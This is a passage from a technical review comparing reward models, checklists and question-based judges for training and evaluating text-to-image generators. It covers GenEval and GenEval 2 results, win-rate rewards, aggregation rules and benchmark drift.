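A reward model with 8 billion parameters that gives each whole answer a single number scored highest. It beat much larger chat models, which counts in favour of whole-output judgments. The older Skywork model, with 27 billion parameters, scored only 40.3%. A Skywork reward model of that size was one of the two that lost to checklists in the instruction-following experiment, so a newer reward model might have narrowed the gap.

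A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predict success in best-of-n selection well, but that reinforcement learning results could be much worse when the reward model and the generator came from different model families. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports that the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train with.

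Benchmarks for multimodal judges tend to be broader. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of written answers from vision-language models. The best judges of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly 72% of the time. The benchmark's successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, also covers generated pictures. But the two outputs in a general preference pair can differ in many ways at once, so accuracy on such pairs doesn't measure how often a judge misses a single wrong part.

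### Pairs matched for style

A better test would use two pictures that differ in one part and are otherwise as alike as possible. Picture A shows three red cups and picture B shows the same scene with two. Editing can leave traces, so researchers should make half of the pairs by removing a cup and half by adding one. They would score both pictures for "three red cups" and again for "two red cups", so that each picture is correct once. The quantity to measure is

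[r(A, three) − r(B, three)] − [r(A, two) − r(B, two)]

Terms that depend only on the picture or only on the prompt cancel. For the invented scores above, the result is 1 − (−1) = 2, whatever the reward model adds for "two". A reward model passes if it ranks A above B for three cups and B above A for two. A reward model that scores only how good a picture looks always fails, because it ranks the same picture first for both prompts.

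Researchers should run the test on a backbone, on the same backbone after preference training, and on a version trained with CrossPairs. They should vary colours and positions as well as counts, and for text they could use pairs of kettle announcements that differ by one comma. If preference training hardly changes the results, Su and colleagues' tests overstated the damage, and defenders of whole-output judgments can reasonably blame the prompt's own term. If the preference-trained version fails where the backbone passes, ordinary comparisons have damaged the score's ability to rank near misses, and collecting more such comparisons is unlikely to repair it.

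A reward model might pass this test and still rank outputs wrongly in practice, because real near misses often look better than correct pictures. The researchers could improve the lighting in the two-cup picture step by step and record when its score for "three red cups" exceeds the correct picture's score. If slightly warmer light is enough to reverse the ranking, the reward model detects the missing cup but gives it too little weight, and a separate check on the count would help more than a better backbone.

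## Whether training on preference scores makes generators more compliant

A reward model that misranks some near misses can still improve a generator if it ranks enough other pictures correctly. The direct test is to train the same generator several times, changing only the reward, and count how many requests each version satisfies. Several projects have done roughly this with images, and their results conflict. In one set of experiments, training on HPSv2 raised one generator's GenEval score by four points and lowered another's by five.

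### Pairs that differ in one known part

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained SDXL, an older image generator, on pairs of whole pictures that no person had chosen between. A generator made pictures from about 50,000 captions, and AI models described what each picture actually showed. The researchers then changed a detail in each description, such as a colour or a number, and had an image editor make the same change in the picture. Spatial relations were hard to edit, so they generated both pictures in those pairs from layouts that placed the objects differently. A vision-language model checked the results, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed.

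This produced pairs of similar pictures, each with its own correct caption. The generator can learn from image pairs to prefer the picture that matches a caption, or from caption pairs to prefer the caption that matches a picture. The full method, BiDPO, uses both pictures and treats each one's own caption as right and the other's as wrong. It can also give half weight to areas outside the edited objects, except when the edit concerns number or position. The table shows scores out of 100 on T2I-CompBench and, in the last column, GenEval's counting task.

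| Training | Colour | Texture | Spatial | Number | GenEval counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 53.1 | 21.2 | 50.1 | 42% |
| Imitation, without comparisons | 58.7 | 52.2 | 21.1 | 50.1 | 37% |
| Image pairs | 67.4 | 59.4 | 23.4 | 39.3 | 15% |
| Caption pairs | 23.3 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 1% |
| BiDPO | 77.0 | 68.9 | 23.2 | 59.8 | 52% |
| BiDPO with region weights | 79.4 | 71.4 | 23.4 | 59.3 | 56% |

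Training on image pairs made the generator better at giving objects the right colours but much worse at counting. The researchers don't explain the drop in counting. Perhaps the original picture always won and the edited one always lost, so training also discouraged whatever the edited pictures had in common. If the editor usually added objects, for example, the generator would learn to draw fewer. In BiDPO, every picture wins once and loses once, so such differences cancel out, much as a picture's appearance does in Su and colleagues' same-picture pairs.

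Training on caption pairs alone ruined the generator. Direct preference optimization rewards a gap between the right and wrong captions, and a generator can probably widen that gap by getting worse at drawing anything for the wrong caption. BiDPO discourages this because each wrong caption is also the right caption for the other picture.

The experiment supports the mathematical argument that comparisons between whole pictures can teach the parts of a specification if the data contain the right near misses. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because the labels are based on the captions and never on which picture has better lighting. The gains were also smaller for whole prompts than for their parts. On GenEval 2, BiDPO raised SDXL's atom-level score from 50.1 to 56.7 but its prompt-level score only from 9.1 to 10.9.

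### GenEval's checks against PickScore

In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on GenEval's own checks and, separately, on PickScore. Training on the checks with a KL term raised its GenEval score to 95% and left its PickScore on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, almost unchanged (22.34 before and 22.37 after). Without the KL term, the model also reached 95% on GenEval, but its PickScore fell to 21.16.

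Training on PickScore raised that score to 23.53. Liu and colleagues don't report how it affected the GenEval score, but in *DiffusionNFT*'s comparison, the PickScore-trained version scored nine points lower on GenEval than the untrained generator. Training on the preference score apparently reduced accuracy, even though training on checks didn't reduce the preference score.

The setup favoured the checks, since the training prompts came from GenEval's own templates. They included seven position prompts and five counting prompts for every prompt about a single object's colour, because SD3.5-M was weakest at position and counting.

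Liu and colleagues also used the checks to create preferences between whole pictures. They labeled the highest-scoring picture in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then applied direct preference optimization. This improved the generator, though less than Flow-GRPO did. Preferences between whole pictures can therefore teach a generator some of what the checks measure, if the checks determine which picture is preferred.

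### When small differences in score become large updates

Preference scores may also cause trouble because Flow-GRPO normalizes them within each group. A group of four pictures that score 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282 gets the same normalized values as a group that scores 1, 2, 2 and 3, so training responds just as strongly to much smaller differences.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe an "illusory advantage", in which a reward model's slight bias towards saturated colours produces a full-strength update even when the pictures are about equally good. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated at around step 160.

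Their remedy is to replace scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Suppose four pictures score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.290, and the last is oversaturated.

| Picture | Score | Normalized score | Win rate | Normalized win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.281 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
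| 3 | 0.282 | −0.32 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 4 (oversaturated) | 0.290 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

Picture 4 still comes first, but the size of its lead no longer matters. The wider spread of win rates compared with scores, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, can't be the whole explanation, because normalization removes differences in spread. A group of equally good pictures still gets a full-strength update unless the judge's verdicts happen to give every picture the same win rate.

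They also converted the ordinary scores of UnifiedReward, a vision-language reward model, into win rates, to separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of the judge. UniGenBench is their own test, with 600 prompts.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | UniGenBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 61.3% |
| UnifiedReward scores | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 68.1% | 64.3% |
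| Direct comparisons by UnifiedReward-Think | 70.5% | 69.5% |

Using win rates accounted for about a quarter of the extra gain on GenEval and an eighth on UniGenBench. The rest came with the new judge, which compares both pictures directly and generates written reasoning. Converting the scores to win rates was enough on its own to reduce a drift towards unnaturally dark pictures. The improvement in compliance therefore seems to come mainly from the better judge, while win rates help mainly with stability.

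When Wang and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts, the GenEval score fell only from 70.5% to 70.1%. A consistent bias toward one kind of picture is probably more damaging than such random errors.

### Checklists and detectors as rewards

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards on four generators. Two are autoregressive, building a picture piece by piece as a language model writes text. The other two, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, are diffusion models. For each prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini writes ten yes/no criteria and checks every picture against them. The reward is the share of criteria met. Some criteria can concern aesthetics, so the reward doesn't purely measure how well a picture follows the prompt.

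The researchers kept the training method and settings fixed for each generator and changed only the reward. The table shows GenEval scores.

| Generator | Before | HPSv2 | Plain CLIP | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, autoregressive) | 52.4% | 55.6% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B, autoregressive) | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2% | 80.2% | 85.2% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1% | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.9% |

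The checklist did best on all four. GenEval's object detector wasn't used in the reward, so the generators can't have gained simply by learning what it scores highly. But o4-mini is also a much more capable judge than HPSv2, and Feng and colleagues didn't train a version in which o4-mini gave each picture one overall score, so their results don't show how much the splitting contributed.

Training with the checklist didn't improve the smallest generator's counting accuracy, which stayed at 25%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to o4-mini, which sometimes miscounts objects in poor pictures, but another of their results suggests that this isn't the full explanation. When they sampled eight pictures from the untrained generator and kept the four that met the most criteria, counting accuracy rose to 37.5%. The checklist evidently contained some information about counts that the generator didn't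 learn from training.

*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained SD3.5-M on 100,000 prompts about spatial relations, using six different rewards with the same settings. In the paper's own reward, a language model splits the prompt into constraints, and detectors check the objects, counts and colours. Qwen2.5-VL then uses the detectors' findings to judge the relations. Training on this reward raised the GenEval score from 67% to 95%, but GenEval uses similar detectors. Without its detectors, the reward raised the score to only 70%.

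That 70% is still useful for comparison, because Zhou and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-VL as an ordinary reward model, which lowered the GenEval score to 61%. Since the judge was the same, the nine-point gap nearly isolates the effect of splitting the request. However, the split version also used step-by-step reasoning and subtracted points for unwanted content. Removing those penalties from the full reward lowered the score by about five points.

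### The results side by side

The table lists the results for whole-picture preferences, followed by those for the edited SDXL pairs in the last two rows. All changes are in percentage points on GenEval. Feng and colleagues used the 11,000 captions, Wang and colleagues used the 5,000 AI-written prompts, and Zhou and colleagues used the 100,000 spatial prompts.

| Generator | Reward | Training prompts | Before | Overall | Counting | Position | Binding |
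|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | HPSv2 | 11,000 captions | 52% | +3 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | UnifiedReward | 11,000 captions | 52% | +5 | +2 | +5 | +7 |
| Phi-3 | HPSv2 | 11,000 captions | 76% | +4 | +6 | +5 | +14 |
| Phi-3 | UnifiedReward | 11,000 captions | 76% | +4 | −4 | +10 | +12 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2 | 11,000 captions | 81% | −1 | −6 | −6 | +6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | UnifiedReward | 11,000 captions | 81% | +2 | +2 | −2 | +6 |
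| Qwen-Image | HPSv2 | 11,000 captions | 84% | −5 | −6 | −12 | −3 |
| Qwen-Image | UnifiedReward | 11,000 captions | 84% | −2 | 0 | −10 | +2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2 | 5,000 AI-written | 63% | −4 | −9 | +3 | −8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | UnifiedReward | 5,000 AI-written | 63% | +4 | +1 | +3 | +7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | UnifiedReward-Think (win rates) | 5,000 AI-written | 63% | +8 | +3 | +8 | +15 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 100,000 spatial | 67% | +7 | +18 | +3 | +4 |
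| SD3.5-M | ImageReward | 100,000 spatial | 67% | +13 | −7 | +42 | +19 |
| SD3.5-M | UnifiedReward | 100,000 spatial | 67% | +22 | +31 | +53 | +20 |
| SD3.5-M | DRM with Step-GRPO | not stated | 63% | +15 | +30 | +13 | +18 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore (in *DiffusionNFT*) | probably users' prompts | 63% | −9 | – | – | – |
| SDXL | Image pairs | edited pictures | 53% | 0 | −27 | +3 | +4 |
| SDXL | BiDPO with region weights | edited pictures | 53% | +9 | +14 | +6 | +4 |

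Only changes within a project are comparable. FLUX.1-dev starts at 63% in one project and 81% in another, probably because Feng and colleagues rewrote GenEval's prompts in more detail. The counting task is small, so changes of a few points could be chance. Small gains in the overall score also call for caution, because Zhou and colleagues raised it by three points with a reward for rendering text correctly, which has little to do with GenEval.

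### Why the results conflict

Much of the variation in results comes from the choice of reward model. UnifiedReward beat the older preference models in five of the six settings that included it and nearly tied in the sixth. On SD3.5-M, with everything else fixed, the overall gain ranged from 7 points with PickScore to 22 with UnifiedReward. This can reasonably be read as support for whole-output judgments, since all these reward models give a picture a single score. But a vision-language backbone isn't enough by itself, because Qwen2.5-VL made the same generator worse.

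Plain CLIP beat HPSv2, its preference-trained relative, on all four of Feng and colleagues' generators. It also did better on counting, where it gains no advantage from GenEval's use of CLIP to check colours. Preference training therefore seems to have made CLIP's scores less useful for improving compliance, at least in these runs.

Training prompts probably matter too. Training on PickScore raised SD3.5-M's score by seven points when the prompts were about spatial relations, but lowered it by nine in *DiffusionNFT*'s comparison, which probably used ordinary user prompts. Pictures for a prompt about several objects often differ in whether the objects are right, so a preference score can reward the correct ones, but pictures for a loosely worded prompt may differ only in style. *DiffusionNFT*'s version may also have been freer to move away from the original model, since Flow-GRPO's usual KL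 coefficient for PickScore is 0.01, while Zhou and colleagues used 0.04.

HPSv2 helped two of Feng and colleagues' generators and harmed the other two, which were the strongest to begin with. All four used the same captions, so prompts can't explain the difference. A generator that satisfies a prompt half the time will get all eight pictures in a group right, or all eight wrong, less than 1% of the time. One that succeeds 95% of the time will get all eight right in 66% of groups. A checklist that gives all eight the same marks causes no update, but preference scores still vary with the pictures' looks, and normalization turns that variation into a full-strength update. *OSPO* (2026) calls a pair preference-ambiguous when both pictures get the same parts right and wrong. Such pairs should become more common as a generator improves.

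This would also explain why long training does damage. Early updates would reward some correct pictures, but later ones would increasingly reward appearance. The collapse with HPSv2 and the falling scores in Su and colleagues' preference-only run are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Lack of headroom is only part of the answer, because training with UnifiedReward brought SD3.5-M to 89%, above Qwen-Image's starting point. Feng and colleagues' stronger generators were also the diffusion models, which they trained with a different algorithm, so the architecture or the algorithm could be responsible instead.

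The largest gains came when the reward resembled the test. Training on GenEval's checks raised SD3.5-M's score on the benchmark's position task from 24% to 99%. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, its score rose from 28.5 to 54.5 for two-dimensional positions and from 59.3 to 67.5 for number, but fell slightly for texture. When Liu and colleagues trained it to draw two to four objects, its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%. The generator clearly learned something general, but less than its GenEval scores suggest.

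### Which parts improve

The table gives per-task results for fifteen runs that used preference reward models. Binding improved in twelve runs and fell in two, both with HPSv2. Position improved in eleven. Counting improved in only eight, and HPSv2 lowered it in four of five runs. The runs share generators and reward models, so they are far from fifteen independent tests.

Other tests gave partly similar results. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the model's T2I-CompBench scores for shape and texture rose by about three points each, but its score for number fell from 61.9 to 56.3. A plausible reason is that people like clear shapes and rich textures whatever the prompt, while a picture with two cups can look as good as one with three.

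Position and binding are harder to assess because the two tests give conflicting results for the same trained generator. HPSv2 training improved FLUX.1-dev's position score on GenEval but lowered its spatial score on T2I-CompBench by six points. It lowered the binding score on GenEval but slightly raised the colour score on T2I-CompBench. The table therefore supports a warning about counting, especially with HPSv2, but it doesn't support a firm ranking of the other parts.

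Results for text also depend on the test. Training with the reward models that were compared with checklists lowered IFEval scores but raised InFoBench scores.

### Changing only the form of the signal

None of these projects kept the generator, prompts, budget and judge the same and changed only whether the judge assessed the whole or the parts. Researchers could do this with one vision-language model as the judge and four versions of the reward:

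- one score for how fully the picture satisfies the prompt
- win rates from comparing pairs of pictures on the same question
- the share of yes answers to one question per atom
- 1 if every answer is yes, and 0 otherwise

For the cup prompt and a group of eight pictures, the six questions require 48 answers. A fair comparison would let the judge score each whole picture six times and average the scores. The judge could also compare each of the 28 possible pairs once or twice, reversing the order of the pictures the second time.

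People should check each requirement separately in the final pictures, so that no version benefits from resembling the test. The researchers should measure accuracy several times during training, because a reward that improves it for 100 steps may hurt it by step 500. They should use a weak generator and a strong one, and repeat each run at least three times. The same design would work for text, with kettle announcements instead of pictures of cups and programs to check the exact constraints.

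If one whole score works as well as the separate answers, Feng and colleagues' gains probably came from a better judge, and developers could drop the checklist. If the separate answers work better with the same judge, splitting the judgment helps. The all-or-nothing version would show whether partial credit matters. It probably does for a weak generator that seldom gets all six parts right.

This design still uses an AI judge, so a second experiment would have to start from human choices. *AutoRubric-T2I* suggests a way, because its rules come from preference data and can stay fixed while the generator trains. Researchers could fit those rules and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to the same choices, then train the same generator on each. A third reward model could learn from people who spent as many hours answering questions about single atoms as others spent making the choices. If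 the generator learned to count only with the third reward model, the choices lacked the information needed to teach it.

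## Whether many small questions judge an output better than one large question

A developer can score a picture for the cup prompt by asking a vision-language model one question about the whole prompt or six questions about its parts. The training experiments don't show which works better, because the runs with a checklist usually also had a stronger judge. Tests of judging can keep the same judge, change only the questions, and compare the scores with people's verdicts on the same pictures.

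### One question or one per part

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced VQAScore, which needs only one question. They insert the prompt into "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no" and take the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, question about the whole prompt)

An older method, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, splits the prompt. The language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, such as "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the method drops any question on which the two disagree. A model that can see the picture then answers the remaining N questions:

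TIFA = number of correct answers / N

When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only 7 unreasonable. This filter removes bad questions but can't reveal a requirement that no question covers. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) also scores a picture by the answers to generated questions about it, but links the questions in a dependency graph, as Ban and colleagues do.

Lin and colleagues object that splitting a prompt into questions can destroy its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG generated the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". A picture in which the happy person sits and the angry one is on the phone could pass both. In their tests, VQAScore, which uses a single question, matched people's judgments better than TIFA or DSG did. But the methods differed in more than the number of questions.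 VQAScore also uses a probability where the other two use a plain right or wrong, and Lin and colleagues consider this important.

Soft-TIFA, from Kamath and colleagues, combines the two ideas. It has one question per atom and records the probability p that the judge gives to each correct answer. There are two versions:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

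The arithmetic mean is meant to track atom-level accuracy, and the geometric mean is meant to track prompt-level accuracy. The questions are generated from templates, which is possible because the prompts were too. Every atom therefore has a question, but no method has this advantage when the prompts come from ordinary users.

### What people found on GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues designed Soft-TIFA for GenEval 2, the test they published in December 2025 to replace GenEval. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of atoms from three to ten. The prompts combine 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and numbers from two to seven, often in odd ways, as in "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo".

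For half the prompts, people marked which atoms each picture got right. Six of the eight generators also received longer versions of the prompts, written by GPT-4o. The "expected" column shows the share of prompts for which a picture would get every atom right if errors were independent, averaged over prompts of three to ten atoms.

| Generator | Atoms right | Prompts right | Prompts expected | Atoms right, longer prompts | Prompts right, longer prompts |
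|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 2.5% | 0.7% | – | – |
| SDXL | 45.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 14.3% | 11.6% | 69.7% | 19.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 29.5% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 76.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30.5% | 85.3% | 35.8% |
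| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 31.0% | 35.8% | 84.4% | 32.3% |

In the best result, Qwen-Image with longer prompts satisfies 85.3% of atoms but satisfies every atom in only 35.8% of prompts. Independent errors would explain nearly all of this gap. At 85.3% per atom, a model would fully satisfy 62% of prompts with three atoms, 20% of prompts with ten, and 38% of prompts on average.

On long prompts, though, both models did worse than multiplication predicts, which the average doesn't show. On the original prompts with three to six atoms, Qwen-Image got 44.5% right, slightly more than the predicted 42%. With seven to ten atoms, it got 9% right, against a predicted 19%. Gemini got 48.5% right on the shorter prompts, against a predicted 47.5%, and 13.5% on the longer ones, against a predicted 24%.

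Part of the reason is that long prompts contain more counts and relations. Qwen-Image got 99% of objects and 86% of attributes right, but only 70% of counts and 60% of positions. If errors were independent, 11% of pictures would be fully correct for a ten-atom prompt with three objects, three attributes, two counts and two positions. People accepted one of 50 (2%). This gives some support to Vatsa and colleagues' view that parts interfere with each other, although the sample is small.

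### How well each score agrees with people

Kamath and colleagues measured agreement by AUROC, the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The table shows results for original and longer prompts combined, with four models as the judge.

| Judge | One question (VQAScore) | TIFA | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
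|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.4 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

With Qwen3-VL, the judge that Kamath and colleagues recommend, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean beat the single question by only 2.1 points. The single question beat TIFA, so splitting the prompt was not enough to outperform it. Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean, which also splits the prompt but uses probabilities and template questions, beat the single question by 0.6 points. Combining the answers with a geometric mean instead added the other 1.5 points.

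The advantage of splitting the question also shrank as the Qwen judges improved, from 6.0 points with Qwen2-VL to 2.1 with Qwen3-VL. With GPT-4o, the single question beat every other method, though Kamath and colleagues caution that it's unclear what probabilities a closed model returns. Defenders of whole-output judgments can reasonably expect the gap to keep closing.

Two features of the comparison make it hard to apply to training. First, the human verdicts came from checking individual atoms, which may favour scores built from the same atoms. Second, AUROC compares pictures for different prompts, while training compares pictures for the same prompt. Short prompts succeed far more often, so a score that ignored the picture and ranked shorter prompts higher would reach an AUROC of about 75 on Gemini's pictures. The table therefore doesn't show which method better distinguishes pictures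 for the same prompt, such as one with three cups from one with two.

### Benchmark drift

A judge that stays the same can become less accurate as generators change, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. The old GenEval's score was within about three points of human judgment for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but it was 7.4 points too low for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 11.0 for Qwen-Image and 17.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

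They attribute the drift to pictures looking less and less like the photographs used to train GenEval's object detector. In one case the detector labelled a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird, perhaps because most toothbrushes in its training photographs were in bathrooms or hands. The rule for positions also fails. It would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two objects' outlines overlap too much.

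Much of the drift would have appeared even if the detector had handled new pictures as well as old ones. At its release, GenEval's verdicts matched people's on 83% of images. If it misjudged 17% of correct pictures and 17% of incorrect ones, whatever generator made them, Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose pictures people pass 42.5% of the time, would score 45.1%. Gemini, whose pictures people pass 93.1% of the time, would score 78.4%. Their actual scores were 44.8% and 75.4%. When most pictures are correct, GenEval wrongly rejects more pictures than it wrongly passes, so its score falls below the human pass rate.

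Vision-language judges can also drift from human judgments as generators change. With the single question, each Qwen judge agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Agreement declined less with the geometric mean of separate answers. That would be an advantage if it also holds during training, when a generator's pictures become less like those its judge scores most accurately.

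### Combining the answers

A rule must combine the judge's answers into one reward. Suppose a prompt has ten parts, and the judge gives a probability of 0.98 to each part that is clearly right and 0.02 to each part that is wrong. The all-or-nothing rule gives a reward of 1 if every probability exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Picture | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
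| All ten parts right | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| One part wrong | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Two parts wrong | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0 |
| All right, but the judge gives each part 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean drops by about a tenth for each error, so a near miss keeps most of its reward. The geometric mean drops by about a third for the first error, and the size of that drop depends on how sure the judge is that the part is wrong. If the judge scored the wrong part 0.001 instead of 0.02, the near miss's reward would fall from 0.66 to 0.49.

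The picture in the last row is correct, but the judge isn't sure of anything, perhaps because the picture is dark. Both means rank it below a picture with a clear error, so training on either one would teach a generator to make its objects obvious. The minimum and the all-or-nothing rule rank the two pictures correctly.

In training, the difference between the two means is smaller than it looks in the table, because Flow-GRPO rescales scores within each group. In a group of the first three pictures, the near miss's rescaled score is 0 with the arithmetic mean, −0.16 with the geometric mean, and −0.71 with either of the stricter rules. The stricter rules discourage near misses much more, but they give a picture with one error the same score as a picture with two. If every picture in a group has an error, the all-or-nothing rule gives the generator nothing to learn from. Gemini got 4% of ten-atom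 prompts right, and at that rate only 28% of groups of eight pictures would contain at least one correct picture.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, since a generator can raise it by getting easy parts right while still miscounting. This makes it a poor measure of success on whole prompts. In *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026), the trained generator and Qwen-Image both have an arithmetic mean of 80.0 on GenEval 2, but their geometric means are 34.0 and 31.4. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a compromise in *Look Back to Move Forward* to train a system that corrects pictures. They count the parts that pass and use the geometric mean mainly to break ties.

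Developers can also show the judge the whole list and let it combine the answers itself. In the medical experiment from *Rubrics as Rewards*, this worked much better than using no list. Such a judge can consider a serious fault that no item mentions. But developers can't see how much weight it gives each item, and it may let good lighting make up for a missing cup. Lists don't always help judges of text, either. The rubrics in *OpenRubrics* made the judge worse at assessing ordinary chat, where there is less to check.

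A single number doesn't show which part failed, whatever rule produces it. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps this information. If the prompt asks for "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three, a vision-language model writes a fuller description of the scene with a blank for the number. The method fills the blank once with "four" and once with "three", then trains the generator on the difference between its predictions for the two descriptions. Details that appear in both, such as a mossy log, largely cancel out.

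This method raised the geometric mean score on GenEval 2 from 31.8 to 49.0 for Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image. Training on the share of questions passed lowered the score to 27.4 with one picture per prompt and raised it to about 38 with four. The better method also used the fuller descriptions, which may explain part of its advantage. Still, the results suggest that answers about parts help more when the generator learns which part to fix.

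### Which method suits which part

No scoring method is best for every kind of requirement. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve automatic scores with human ratings of 2,400 pictures from T2I-CompBench++. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. ImageReward and HPS are preference reward models.

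| Kind of requirement | One question (VQAScore) | TIFA | DSG | ImageReward | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.58 | DA Score (0.77) |
| Shape | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 | ImageReward |
| Texture | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.73 | ImageReward |
| Position, two dimensions | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 | VQAScore |
| Position, three dimensions | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.40 | DSG |
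| Other relations | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.51 | HPS (0.54) |
| Number | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 | TIFA |
| Complex prompts | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.42 | VQAScore |

Averaged over the eight rows, the single question scores highest at 0.53, followed by ImageReward at 0.51. DSG averages 0.47 and TIFA 0.42. The single question had clear leads on two-dimensional position and on complex prompts, although advocates of splitting would expect it to struggle with complex prompts. DA Score, which asks about an object and its attribute together, did best on colour. This suggests that questions should keep an object and its attribute together, because "Is there a red cup?" tests binding and the separate questions "Is there a cup?" and "Is anything red?" don't.

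With about 300 pictures in each row, differences of less than about 0.1 could be chance, including TIFA's lead on number. The methods didn't all use the same model to answer their questions, and the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and from methods built on early Stable Diffusion models. Kasaei and colleagues also found that question-based scores, including VQAScore, cluster near 1. This makes it hard to rank good pictures, and training a strong generator requires ranking them.

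### Scores of newer systems

Generators have improved on GenEval 2 since it was published, and the largest gains have come from systems that check a picture and try again. The table gives geometric means on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Generator | One attempt | Improved | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 44.6 | – | – |
| Nano Banana 2 (2026) | 63.4 | – | – |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31.8 | 49.0 | training by Li and colleagues |
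| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 34.2 | 71.5 | checking and correcting, in *EPIC* |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 29.0 | 84.3 | checking and correcting, by Wang and colleagues |

The judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, while people passed only 31.0% of its pictures, so these scores are not percentages of correct pictures. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Li and colleagues replaced the usual Qwen3-VL judge with a model from another family, InternVL3.5, the untrained Qwen-Image-2512 scored 48.8 instead of 31.8, an increase about as large as the one from training.

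Systems that correct their own pictures rely on judging them part by part. In *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the prompt into yes/no questions, and a vision-language model answers them for each picture. The system rewrites the prompt and tries again, making up to five attempts, and keeps the picture that passes the most questions. This raised Qwen-Image-2512's score from 29.0 to 70.4. Wang and colleagues' system can also edit any earlier picture, and it submits the one with the highest geometric mean. The benchmark also scores pictures by a geometric mean, so some of the gain may come from choosing pictures that such a score overrates.

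*EPIC* includes a more direct comparison of whole and separate judgments. Generating 32 pictures and keeping the one with the best overall score raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B to 41.6. A restricted version of the paper's method, which generated new pictures until one passed separate checks, reached 64.0 with about 19 pictures per prompt. That version also reworded the prompts, which accounts for some of the difference.

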